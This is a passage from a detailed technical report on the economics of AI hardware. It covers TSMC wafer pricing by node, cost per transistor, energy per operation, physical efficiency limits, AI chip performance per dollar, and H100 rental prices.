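| $27,000 | $30,000 | TrendForce, higher N3 price | +11% | −3% |

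The reports agree fairly well on the price of N2 but disagree on N3. Jones has the best credentials here. His cost model at TechInsights covers individual machines and process steps, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* (2025). Before N3 entered production, he projected a price below $20,000, while a few of TechInsights' customers insisted it would be $20,000–25,000. He later worked out from TSMC's financial reports that the price at high volume was thousands of dollars below $20,000.

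The N3 wafer prices given by Jones in February 2025 and by the Taiwanese report in October probably apply to different customers. Jones points out that TSMC charges far less for large orders. If both prices applied to the same customers, N3 wafers became at least 25% more expensive in eight months, far more than any price rise reported for that period. Jones also expected large customers to pay less than $30,000 for an N2 wafer, because an increase of more than 50% for 15% more density would drive them to Intel and Samsung.

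Reports from 2026 support the smaller gap between the nodes, but they also describe rising prices for both. In August, *追随三星，台积电所有制程，涨价10~15%？* (董) again gave $30,000 as the starting price of N2, 10–20% above N3. TSMC had already raised the price of some N3 wafers by up to 15% for the second half of the year. If a $26,000 N3 wafer went up by the full 15% and N2 stayed at $30,000, the two would cost about the same, and moving to N2 would make transistors 13% cheaper, but only because N3 had become more expensive.

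Shilov (2026), in *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services*, reported that TSMC planned to raise prices on advanced nodes again in 2027, by 5–10%. Customers who want more capacity for high-performance chips than they originally ordered would pay another 10–15%. By November, Taiwanese chip designers had begun to receive notices of higher prices for early 2027. The increases could reach 20%, according to TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026).

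TSMC's average wafer price is a poor substitute for these figures because it rises whenever customers move to a more expensive node, even if no node's price changes and the new transistors are cheaper. TrendForce's *TSMC Addresses Speculations of a 20% Wafer ASP Increase* (2026) recounts an exchange about the average price on the company's January 2026 earnings call. An analyst asked about a second year of increases of around 20%, and the finance chief, Wendell Huang, replied that each new node has its own pricing.

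### Why wafers became more expensive

Newer nodes need more processing and more expensive machines. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints finer lines than older tools can, but one machine costs around $200 million. The first version of TSMC's 3 nm node used EUV for about 25 layers, almost twice as many as N5, according to Patel and Ahmad. N3E cut this to 19 by giving up some density. N2 adds a new type of transistor, whose gate surrounds thin sheets of silicon. To make it, a factory deposits extra layers between the sheets and then etches them away, and each added step can introduce defects.

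Equipment makes up about 80% of the initial cost of a factory, so these changes make factories more expensive to build. Bajarin estimates that capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion at N5 and costs $28–30 billion at N2 and A16. At the last major transition, TSMC could reuse 60–70% of its equipment, but the new transistors and power wiring on the back of the wafer make much of the old equipment obsolete.

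Bajarin's figures come to about $5,300 per wafer at N5 and $9,300–10,000 at N2 when spread over five years of full production, or 3 million wafers. The difference of $4,000–4,700 is less than a third of the $15,000 increase in the reported wafer price. But a foundry that wants a 53% gross margin has to charge $2.13 for every dollar of cost, so it would have to raise the price by $8,500–9,900 to keep that margin.

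TSMC can raise prices because customers have few alternatives; it took 70% of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2025. Culpium's *TSMC Clients Handed Price Hikes Across All Advanced Nodes* reports that in early 2026, TSMC's leadership told sales staff to find ways to charge more, after memory makers had raised their prices sharply. The increases apply to every node at 7 nm and below and appear to be 5–10%. TSMC told Culpium that it doesn't comment on pricing and that its strategy is "strategic, not opportunistic". Samsung, the obvious alternative, raised its 4 nm and 5 nm prices by 10–15% in July.

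Location adds something too. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, has said that chips from TSMC's Arizona factory cost 5–20% more than those from Taiwan.

### Slowed, stalled or reversed?

The decline has clearly slowed. Even with the optimistic peak densities in the Live in the Future table, the cost per transistor fell by only 9% a year between 28 nm and 3 nm, compared with the 20–30% a year that Flamm calculated for earlier decades. The 13.5% saving on logic from N5 to N3E took more than three years, or 4–5% a year.

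The claim that cost per transistor stalled at 28 nm is too broad. It fits low-volume products and may fit many foundry customers, but Intel's cost per transistor kept falling, and high-volume logic probably became cheaper at some later nodes. The evidence is better for a stall since N5, at least for chips with the usual share of SRAM and analog circuits. Patel and Ahmad's figures for N3E imply one, and Bajarin also describes the cost as roughly flat up to that node.

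Bajarin argues that the trend has since reversed, with the cost per billion transistors on a large AI chip rising from about $5.40 at N5 to about $11 at A16. TSMC's claims imply that A16 is about 1.6 times as dense as N5 for a typical chip, so for his figures to hold, a square millimetre of working silicon would have to cost about 3.3 times as much. At $30,000, an A16 wafer would cost only twice as much as an N5 wafer, which would put the cost per billion transistors below $7 if yields were equal. Getting near $11 would require much lower yields or a much higher wafer price. Shilov's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* attributes a rumoured $45,000 price to A16, but TechNode attributes it to the 1.4 nm node after it. A rise at A16 seems likely, but a doubling depends on unpublished numbers.

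The price increases of 2026 are firmer evidence of a reversal, because they don't depend on any estimate of density. An N5 wafer holds as many transistors as it did last year, so if its price rises by 5–10%, so does the price of each transistor. Customers then pay more per transistor, but TSMC's own cost may not have changed. Separating changes in price from changes in cost would require data on costs and margins by node. TechInsights' *TSMC Leading Edge Wafer Pricing and Corporate Outlook* (2026) models these for N5, N3 and N2, but it is published on TechInsights' own platform, and part of it is available only to paying subscribers.

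## Energy per operation

An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second while drawing 700 watts. Each operation therefore takes about 0.7 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule), or 1.4 trillion FLOP/s per watt.

### Where the energy goes

A chip represents ones and zeros as high and low voltages. To change one into the other, it has to charge or discharge a transistor's gate and the wire connected to it, which costs

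energy per switch = ½ × capacitance × voltage²

Wires account for much of the capacitance. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives wire capacitance as about 2 picofarads per centimetre, unchanged between 2007 and 2022. At 1 volt, sending a bit one millimetre therefore takes ½ × 0.2 pF × (1 V)² = 0.1 pJ. *Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware* (Dally, 2023) gives the same figure and estimates that an addition takes about 0.001 pJ per bit. Sending a bit across a large GPU die, about 28 mm wide, takes 2,800 times as much energy as adding it.

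Transistors also lose some energy to leakage, the problem that ended Dennard scaling. Ho and colleagues calculate that 80 billion older, flat transistors would leak 520 watts, most of an H100's power budget. Modern transistors, whose gates wrap around a fin of silicon, leak far less. The whole chip would lose only a hundredth of a watt at the rate measured for one such type. Fast chips probably leak more, but switching now uses most of the energy.

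Fetching data from outside the chip uses more energy than anything else a chip does. The classic figures come from Horowitz (2014) and describe a chip at the 45 nm node. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (Lee and Bruck, 2026) restates them as 0.4–3.7 pJ for a floating-point operation, 10–100 pJ for a read from on-chip cache, and 1,300–2,600 pJ for fetching 64 bits from off-chip memory. A fetch from off-chip memory thus used at least 350 times as much energy as a floating-point operation.

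The comparison looks similar for an H100. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) uses figures of 0.52 pJ for a 16-bit operation and 11.68 pJ for each bit read from HBM. Fetching one 16-bit number then takes 187 pJ, about as much energy as 360 operations.

Other estimates for HBM are much lower. *RPU* (2026) cites 3.44 pJ per bit for HBM3E, a recent generation. At that rate, a fetch would use about as much energy as 100 operations. Part of the difference probably comes from how much of the data's path each estimate includes. Dally puts a memory access at 5 pJ per bit, but adds another 4.8 pJ for a 48 mm round trip across the GPU.

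These ratios exaggerate memory's share of the energy in AI, because a chip can use each number many times after fetching it. In the H100 figures above, fetching a byte from HBM uses as much energy as 180 operations, so arithmetic uses more energy than memory when there are more than 180 operations per byte fetched. Multiplying large matrices, as in training, usually meets that condition. Generating text often doesn't, because the chip has to read the model's parameters again for each new token. *Upright DRAM on Logic* (2026) models a large AI chip and finds that memory draws at most 6% of the power while the chip processes a long prompt, but up to 33% while it generates an answer. The 33% may be too low, because it is based on the processor drawing full power even when much of it is idle.

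### Why efficiency slowed

Because voltage enters the formula squared, lowering it was the most effective way to save energy. Once voltage stopped falling, around the end of Dennard scaling, each new node saved much less energy. Borkar (2013), of Intel, expected density to keep rising by a factor of 1.75–2 per node down to 5 nm, but supply voltage to stay almost flat.

*The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (Lemieux and Overton, 2026) reports that a 32-bit multiplication takes 1.31 pJ at 7 nm. Horowitz's figure for 45 nm was 3.7 pJ, so the energy fell by a factor of 2.8 over five nodes. Under Dennard scaling, it would have fallen by a factor of 1.4^15, or about 160. Even shrinking at a constant voltage should have reduced it by a factor of 1.4^5, or about 5.4, but lengths shrank less than the node names suggest. Fetching 64 bits from ordinary DDR memory still took about 1,300 pJ.

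Designers can still lower the voltage if they accept a slower chip. Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, describes a 5 nm test chip that runs at 1,760 MHz at 1.05 volts and at 152 MHz at 0.46 volts. By the formula, the lower voltage cuts the energy per switch about fivefold, but the chip is nearly twelve times slower. To make up the lost speed, a company would need nearly twelve times as much silicon. That trade became more attractive as transistors got cheaper every year, but the cost per transistor has now roughly stalled, which also holds back energy efficiency.

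The slowdown also appears in the long-run trend for all computers, known as Koomey's law. Studies that Ho and colleagues cite found that operations per joule doubled about every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and every 2.7 years after that. Energy per operation fell from about 100 joules in the 1940s to picojoules in modern accelerators, according to *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

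### What has improved it since

AI chips have done better than that slower trend, partly because they use numbers with fewer bits. The number of logic gates in a multiplier grows with the square of the number of significant digits. A standard 32-bit number has 24 significant binary digits, while bfloat16, a 16-bit format that Google developed for AI, has 8. A bfloat16 multiplier should therefore need about a ninth as many gates as a 32-bit one. In the 7 nm figures from Lemieux and Overton, it uses about a sixth of the energy (0.21 pJ against 1.31 pJ). The energy needed to move a number around the chip is also proportional to its length in bits, so moving a 16-bit number takes half as much energy as moving a 32-bit one.

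The savings continue at lower precision. Dally's test chip performed 39 trillion operations per joule at 8 bits and over 90 trillion at 4 bits, with half of the inputs set to zero. But a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so there is little left to gain from lowering precision further.

Units dedicated to matrix multiplication also save energy by performing many multiplications per instruction. Before a processor can calculate anything, it has to fetch and decode an instruction and then fetch the numbers. Dally estimates that this overhead uses about 30 pJ, 20 times the 1.5 pJ used by the 16-bit multiply-and-add that follows. With a matrix instruction, the overhead falls to 22% of the energy used for the arithmetic. *TokenJoule* (2026) lists the energy of 16-bit arithmetic on Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100. An operation takes 0.70 pJ on the matrix units and 12.97 pJ on the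 general-purpose ones, nearly 19 times as much. Designers get this gain only once, when they add the units.

The energy needed to move data depends mostly on how far it travels. At 7 nm, Lemieux and Overton give 1,300 pJ for fetching 64 bits from DDR memory, 350 pJ from an early generation of HBM, which sits beside the processor, and 7.5 pJ from a small memory on the chip itself. On-chip memory saves energy only if it holds the data the processor needs. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (2016) notes that if an off-chip access uses about a hundred times as much energy as a local one, on-chip memory must serve more than 99% of requests, or off-chip accesses will use most of the memory energy.

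HBM's energy efficiency is improving slowly. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026) models HBM4 and finds that it needs 4–10% less energy per bit than HBM3E at the same speed. When each runs at its top speed, the saving is at most 6%. Smaller memory stacks would save energy by shortening the wires. *RPU* proposes one that needs 1.45 pJ per bit, less than half as much as HBM3E, but costs 1.8 times as much per gigabyte.

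Another approach is to put processors inside the memory chips. UPMEM, which makes such chips, reported that a 64-bit operation took 170 pJ instead of 3,010 pJ. Lee, who works for the memory maker SK Hynix, and Bruck consider this approach promising. But they also cite an independent test in which UPMEM's chips used 11–20% less energy in some database operations and 58% more in others.

### How fast AI hardware is improving

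Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of leading chips doubled every two years. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) repeats the 40% figure but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years. These figures are inconsistent, since growth of 40% a year doubles efficiency in ln 2 ÷ ln 1.4 ≈ 2.1 years, and a doubling time of 2.7 years means growth of only 29% a year. The 40% is probably right, because it roughly matches the two-year doubling time found in 2024. The 2.7 years may come from an older estimate for 32-bit arithmetic on GPUs, which Ho and colleagues mention.

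Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the energy efficiency of whole AI supercomputers grew 34% a year between 2019 and 2025 (90% confidence interval 25–43%). They calculated efficiency by dividing peak speed by the power needed for the entire site, including cooling. Nearly all of the gain came from better chips, but this is partly a result of the method. Where owners hadn't reported their power use, Pilz and colleagues estimated it from the chips and assumed that the other computing equipment always draws a fixed proportion of the chips' power.

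*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports the fastest growth, with 16-bit performance per watt rising by 55% a year for Nvidia's best data-centre GPU of each year since 2007.

| What improved | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers in general | 1946–2000 | 59% | 1.5 years | Ho and colleagues |
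| Computers in general | after 2000 | 29% | 2.7 years | Ho and colleagues |
| Leading AI chips | up to 2024 | 40% | 2.1 years | Epoch AI |
| Whole AI supercomputers, 16-bit | 2019–2025 | 34% | 2.4 years | Pilz and colleagues |
| Nvidia's top GPUs, 16-bit | 2007–2025 | 55% | 1.6 years | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| Nvidia's top GPUs, memory bandwidth per watt | 2007–2025 | 19% | 3.9 years | Del Sozzo and colleagues |

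The 55% includes two gains that won't happen again. One is the switch from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic, which counts as progress because Nvidia's GPUs had no 16-bit hardware before 2016 and Del Sozzo and colleagues use 32-bit speeds for the early years. The other is the arrival of matrix units in 2017. Epoch AI says that the B200 of 2024 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, a gain of only about 32% a year. For forecasts at a fixed number format, 30–40% a year looks like a better guide than 55%.

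These rates are based on peak speed and rated power, and real workloads may differ from both. In particular, software that waits for memory gains less from faster arithmetic, and memory bandwidth per watt has grown slowly. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) notes that the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

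### Watts per dollar

More efficient chips don't necessarily reduce the power that AI uses, because each dollar also buys more computing:

watts per dollar = (FLOP/s per dollar) ÷ (FLOP/s per watt)

Epoch AI finds that the two terms on the right have grown at about the same rate, so the watts per dollar spent on AI chips have stayed roughly flat, though its figures are also consistent with a slight rise or fall. It estimates that performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, which implies that watts per dollar rise by 6% a year (1.49 ÷ 1.40). On the longer-run trend, in which performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, watts per dollar fall by 6% a year.

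The data from Pilz and colleagues are consistent with this. The hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers grew 1.9-fold a year and their power needs 2.0-fold, so watts per dollar rose by about 5% a year. But for single GPUs, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the price of Nvidia's top model rose by 22.7% a year and its rated power by 8.6%, so watts per dollar fell by 11% a year. Their data go back to 2007, when these GPUs were far cheaper, and they don't adjust prices for inflation. During the AI boom, watts per dollar seem to have been roughly flat.

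If watts per dollar stay flat, total power grows in proportion to spending on chips. In March 2025, xAI's Colossus supercomputer had hardware worth about $7 billion and needed about 300 megawatts, or 43 watts per $1,000. At that ratio, $100 billion of hardware needs about 4.3 gigawatts. A company that spends the same amount on more efficient chips gets more computing, but its power use hardly changes. Spending is therefore a better starting point than efficiency for forecasting how much electricity AI will need.

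Power has grown quickly along with spending. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the capacity of all AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Since mid-2024, the capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every ten months.

Saving power outside the chips can bring only a limited gain. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that less than half of the power in an AI data centre goes to the chips. Colossus, for example, has a supply of 1,500 watts for each of its 200,000 chips, and each chip draws about 700 watts. Even if cooling, networking and everything else used no power, the same supply could run only about twice as many chips. Improving chip efficiency by 40% a year achieves the same gain in about two years.

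Electricity stays a fairly stable share of the cost of computing as long as electricity prices and chip lifetimes don't change. Ho and colleagues calculate that the electricity to run an H100 at full power for five years costs about $3,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a tenth of the chip's price.

### How far efficiency can still improve

Physics sets a minimum energy use for chips that work like today's. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat. Ordinary logic gates release roughly a thousand to a million times as much with each switch, according to *Photons = Tokens* (2026). They can't reach the minimum, because random thermal motion would then flip bits. Ho and colleagues estimate that reliable storage takes 10 to 100 times the Landauer minimum.

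To find a practical limit, they consider a chip that calculates with 4-bit numbers. In their model, an operation switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors and charges an equal number of short wires at 0.1–0.6 volts. Switching each transistor takes 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules. They draw random values from these ranges and get a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule. The energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, so they divide by 16 to convert this to 16-bit operations. This gives 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of an H100.

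At 40% a year, a 200-fold gain takes 16 years, which would bring chips to the limit around 2038, counting from the H100's release in 2022. One standard deviation in the model is a factor of five, so the remaining gain could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold, which would move the date to 2033 or 2043. The estimate also divides by 16 to convert from 4 to 16 bits. On real chips, halving the number of bits only doubles the speed, and dividing by 4 instead would leave room for an 800-fold gain.

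The limit also covers only the arithmetic and its nearest wires, so the energy needed to fetch data could stop progress sooner. But the limit doesn't apply to analog or optical computing, or to chips that recover the energy of each switch instead of turning it into heat.

*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, which promotes an alternative to today's chips, puts the floor much higher, at around 0.1 pJ per operation. An H100 uses only seven times that much. But this can't be a general limit, because Dally's test chip already needs only about 0.01 pJ for a 4-bit operation. Dally thinks several orders of magnitude of improvement remain but are getting harder to achieve.

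An industry roadmap cited by Ho and colleagues projects that the supply voltage will fall only from about 0.7 to 0.6 volts, which would cut energy per operation by a factor of 1.4, and that the gate pitch will shrink from 48 to 38 nm by 2037. Most of a 200-fold gain in energy efficiency would have to come from other improvements.

Energy efficiency also limits how cheap computing can become. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 36 million joules, enough for about 5 × 10^19 operations on an H100 at its peak speed. Even if the chips were free, a dollar couldn't buy more computing than that without better efficiency or cheaper electricity. A 200-fold gain in efficiency would raise this limit to about 10^22 operations per dollar.

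## Performance per dollar of AI chips

An AI chip's performance per dollar can vary widely depending on which speed and which price are used, because every chip has several of each. The table shows three of the H100's speeds, each divided by the manufacturing cost that Cottier and colleagues estimated, by the 2025 price that Epoch AI uses, and by that price plus a share of the server and network costs.

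| Billions of operations per second per dollar, for one H100 | Manufacturing cost ($5,300) | Chip price ($26,000) | Installed cost ($52,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 6.4 | 1.3 | 0.65 |
| 16-bit | 187 | 38 | 19 |
| 8-bit | 373 | 76 | 38 |

The highest figure is more than 500 times the lowest. Growth rates also depend on which figure is used, because the ratios between the figures shift when chip designers add circuits for new number formats or their profit margins change.

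### Which speed to count

Epoch AI cites a 2019 analysis of GPUs by Bergal, in which performance per dollar doubled every 4.4 years at 32 bits and every 3.0 years at 16 bits. For 16-bit instructions that multiply and add in one step, it doubled every 1.8 years. Epoch AI doubts the 1.8-year figure, which it thinks comes from only nine data points, but the other two still differ by 1.4 years.

Total Processing Performance (TPP) partly corrects for differences in precision by multiplying speed by bit length. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the B200 at 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. The H100 has no 4-bit circuits, so its top speed is 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The B200's top speed is 4.5 times the H100's, but its TPP is only 2.3 times as high (36,000 against 15,800).

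TPP also has a drawback, because it doesn't reflect the gain from switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. The switch gives a developer twice as many operations from the same chip, which is a real saving if the model turns out equally good.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of chip shipments, measures speed with 8-bit numbers instead, because developers now widely use them. Epoch AI notes that the choice rarely affects comparisons between chips, since halving the length of the numbers usually doubles a chip's speed.

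### Epoch AI's series for 2023–2025

Epoch AI's price series, published in 2026, covers 24 chips and takes an average over everything sold in a quarter:

performance per dollar = sum of (TPP × chips sold) ÷ sum of (price × chips sold)

A chip therefore counts in proportion to the money spent on it. Prices are in constant 2025 dollars.

By this measure, a dollar bought 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second in the first quarter of 2023 and 1.4 × 10^12 in the last quarter of 2025. An exponential trend fitted to the twelve quarters grows by 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36–66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Without the inflation adjustment, it grows by 45% a year.

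The growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most of the money was going to the H100. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200 and two versions for large racks, the GB200 and GB300. Blackwell's share of spending rose from 20% in the last quarter of 2024 to 79% a year later. Chips bought in 2024 averaged 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 averaged 91% more than those bought in 2024.

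Comparing only the first and last quarters gives average growth of 40% a year. The fitted trend is steeper, at 49%, because most of the growth came late in a short series. In the final quarter, when Blackwell already dominated, the average rose by less than 3%. A forecaster who extends the 49% trend therefore assumes that new generations will keep arriving about as quickly as Blackwell did, with similar gains.

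| Chip, last quarter of 2025 | Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) | Share of spending | Whose price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100/H200 | 1.00 | 1% | outside buyers' |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.76 | 26% | outside buyers' |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.33 | 53% | outside buyers' |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | 2% | Amazon's own |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | 3% | Google's own |
| Other | 2.42 | 15% | mixed |
| All chips | 2.33 | 100% | mixed |

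The GB300's score of 2.33 is probably based on its 4-bit speed. At 8 bits, it is only about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026). A score of 2.33 based on that speed would imply a price of about $28,000, hardly more than an H100's, but Epoch AI says that recent chips have become more expensive. If a GB300 costs $40,000, for example, a buyer who works at 8 bits gets about 1.6 times as much speed per dollar as with an H100, rather than 2.33 times. The choice between TPP and 8-bit speed rarely matters, but it may matter for the GB300, which accounted for more than half of the spending.

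### Why Google's chip scores so high

Google's TPU v6e delivers almost six times as much performance per dollar as an H100 in this series, mostly because Epoch AI prices the two chips differently. For the H100, it uses what Nvidia's customers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit. Google designs the TPU itself and has mainly used it in its own data centres, so Epoch AI uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners, which covers production and the partners' smaller margins.

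A Bloomberg report in Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026) puts Nvidia's gross margin at 75%, so its customers pay four dollars for every dollar of production cost. If Google sold the v6e at the same margin, the chip's score would fall from 5.88 to about 1.5, higher than the H100's but lower than either Blackwell chip's. The comparison is rough because the price Google pays already includes a partner's margin, and the 75% is an average across everything Nvidia sells.

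Both prices are correct. Google does get computing this cheaply, which matters for a forecast of what Google can afford to train. But a startup that rents TPUs from Google also pays Google's margin, which the series excludes.

The trend can also move without any change in the chips if the mix of prices changes. In the last quarter of 2025, the v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 together accounted for 5% of spending but 11% of performance. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, Google's main partner, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the previous quarter. If TPUs priced at Google's cost take a larger share of spending, average performance per dollar rises. But Google has begun to sell TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic, and Epoch AI plans to include what these customers pay in its cost estimates, which would lower the TPU's measured performance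 per dollar.

### The slower trend in older data

A 2022 Epoch AI study covered 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021. Their 32-bit performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or grew 33% a year. Among the 26 models that researchers commonly used for machine learning, it doubled every 2.07 years, or grew 40% a year. For only the GPUs with the best performance per dollar in each month, the doubling time was 2.95 years. Epoch AI concluded that a doubling time of about 2.5 years best described the period.

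The newer series grows faster partly because it gives most of the weight to Nvidia's data-centre chips, while the old study counted every model once, so a gaming card that few people bought counted as much as a bestseller. The old study also used 32-bit speed, which leaves out the matrix units that AI chips use for shorter numbers, and Nvidia put much of its effort into those units.

Buyers can also move to better chips faster than the chips improve. Epoch AI suspected in 2022 that this explained part of the faster growth among machine-learning GPUs, because AI labs were spending more to get top models. It therefore preferred the slower trend as a measure of the hardware. The new series weights each chip by spending, so it includes these shifts. It is a good guide to how much computing AI companies get for their money, but not as good a guide to how fast the technology improves.

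Some of the gap may be noise. The newer estimate of the doubling time, 1.7 years, has a 90% interval of 1.4–2.3 years, and the older estimate for machine-learning GPUs has a 95% interval of 1.54–3.13 years, so the two are compatible.

The faster rate also appears over a period longer than three years. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, has roughly 200 times the performance of its P100, a data-centre chip from 2016, at about 5.5 times the price after inflation. The GB300 therefore delivers about 37 times the performance per dollar. Over the nine years, performance grew by about 80% a year and the price by 21%, so performance per dollar again grew by 49% a year. The comparison covers only two chips, both expensive, and part of the gain came from adding matrix units, which the P100 lacked and which Nvidia can't add a second time.

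### What peak speed leaves out

A chip generating text often runs well below its peak speed because it can't read data from memory fast enough. Nvidia's H200 has the same processor die as the H100, and therefore the same TPP, but it has 141 GB of memory instead of 80 GB and reads it 43% faster. According to *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, by the venture capital firm Wing, the H200 generates text with Llama 70B, an open language model, up to 1.9 times as fast as the H100. The faster memory can't account for all of this speedup. Most of the rest probably comes from the extra capacity, which lets the chip serve more users at once and share each reading of the parameters among them.

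Epoch AI's price series includes none of this gain because sales figures combine the H100 and H200, and Epoch AI uses the H100's specifications for both.

However, the H200's gain depends on the workload. According to Amazon's advice to its cloud customers, as cited by Nexithon Technologies, the H200 has only 9% more throughput than the H100 and costs about 17% more. In that comparison, the best value for many medium-sized models is another Nvidia GPU, the L40S, which has about 70% of the H100's throughput at less than 60% of its cost. The H200 delivers about a quarter less throughput per dollar than the L40S.

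Jason Li of Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026). The index compares chips on modelled workloads for inference, which means running a trained model rather than training it. It accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Nexithon Technologies reports that for AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, the GB300 has roughly 25 times the capacity of an H100 on the index, though its 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high.

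Capacity also depends on how the chips are connected. A GB300 in a rack that links 72 chips has about 1.9 times the modelled capacity of a B300, which has the same silicon but is linked in a group of eight.

If a GB300 costs $40,000 and has 25 times the capacity of an H100 that costs $26,000, it provides about 16 times as much agentic inference per dollar, compared with 2.33 times in Epoch AI's price series. The true figure must be somewhat lower, because part of the GB300's advantage comes from the rack, which the chip price leaves out. Still, the improvement for this kind of work is several times what the peak figures show.

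The gap is smaller for the world's whole supply of AI chips, which includes both old and new ones. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026) combines the index with chip sales and finds that capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. This result comes from a model of the hardware rather than a count of tokens that companies served, so it could be wrong if real agents use memory differently from how the model represents them.

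None of this applies directly to training, which depends less on memory. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (early 2026) says that large models of a common type run best on racks like the GB300's, while the H100 can still offer the best value for training. Peak speed multiplied by utilisation remains a reasonable measure for training costs, but it can be off by a factor of ten for the cost of running agents.

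Benchmarks measure actual work, which avoids the modelling, but their results depend on how the tester runs the system. Nexithon Technologies describes a test of Nvidia's newest rack system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, published in November 2026 by MLCommons, an industry body. With 1,536 requests at once, the system produced 48,929 tokens per second. Each user got 32 tokens per second, and one in ten waited more than nine seconds for the first token. With five requests at once, each user got 161 tokens per second, but the system produced only 804 per second in total. If the system costs the same per hour in both cases, each token costs 61 times as much with five requests as with 1,536.

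Changes outside the chip can matter as much as a new chip generation. WEKA, which sells data storage, and the cloud company Nebius ran long coding sessions on a server with eight B300 chips. When they added shared storage for text the model had already processed, the server produced 3.7 times as many tokens per GPU-hour, largely because it didn't have to process that text again. WEKA has an interest in the result, but some improvement is plausible because 60% of the work of processing text before generating a response had been repetition.

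Performance can also be measured per unit of power. Artificial Analysis replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can support per megawatt while each still runs at an acceptable speed. That number may matter more than performance per dollar to a company that can't get more electricity.

### From production cost to price

The processor silicon is a small part of an AI chip's price. Bajarin estimates a cost of $5.40 per billion transistors, which puts the silicon in an H100 at about $430. That is 8% of the H100's estimated manufacturing cost and less than 2% of its $26,000 price. If wafers doubled in price, Nvidia could cover the extra cost by raising the H100's price by 1.7%. This is a large part of why performance per dollar can keep growing when the cost per transistor has stalled.

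The other $4,900 or so of manufacturing cost is mainly for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), packaging and testing. Nvidia doesn't publish the split, but if HBM made up half of the $5,300 total, a doubling of HBM prices would add $2,650 to the cost of making each H100. Nvidia could recover that amount by raising the H100's price by 10%, but it would have to raise the price by 50% to keep the same percentage margin.

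By the estimates above, the H100 has a gross margin of about 80%, slightly higher than Nvidia's overall 75%. The Bloomberg report attributes Nvidia's high prices to demand that TSMC can't keep up with and a lack of good alternatives. Chips like the H100 developed from graphics processors for gaming PCs, which sold for hundreds of dollars.

If competitors forced Nvidia's gross margin down from 75% to 50%, the price would halve, because production costs would make up half of it instead of a quarter. Performance per dollar would double, a gain that takes 1.7 years at a growth rate of 49% a year. A forecaster who expects strong competition from Google, Amazon or AMD could reasonably expect performance per dollar to grow faster for a few years, but only until the margin had shrunk.

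### Rents fell, then rose

Many AI companies rent their chips by the hour. The quantity that matters to them is

operations per dollar = peak speed × utilisation × 3,600 ÷ hourly rent

The table applies the formula to the H100, using its 16-bit speed and a utilisation of 40%. The rents are for one-year contracts and come from the price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 providers and customers each month and publishes the middle half of the rents they report.

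| Period | Hourly rent | Midpoint | Operations per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | $3.05 | 4.7 × 10^17 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | $2.35 | 6.1 × 10^17 |
| First quarter of 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $1.95 | 7.3 × 10^17 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $1.70 | 8.4 × 10^17 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.35 | 6.1 × 10^17 |
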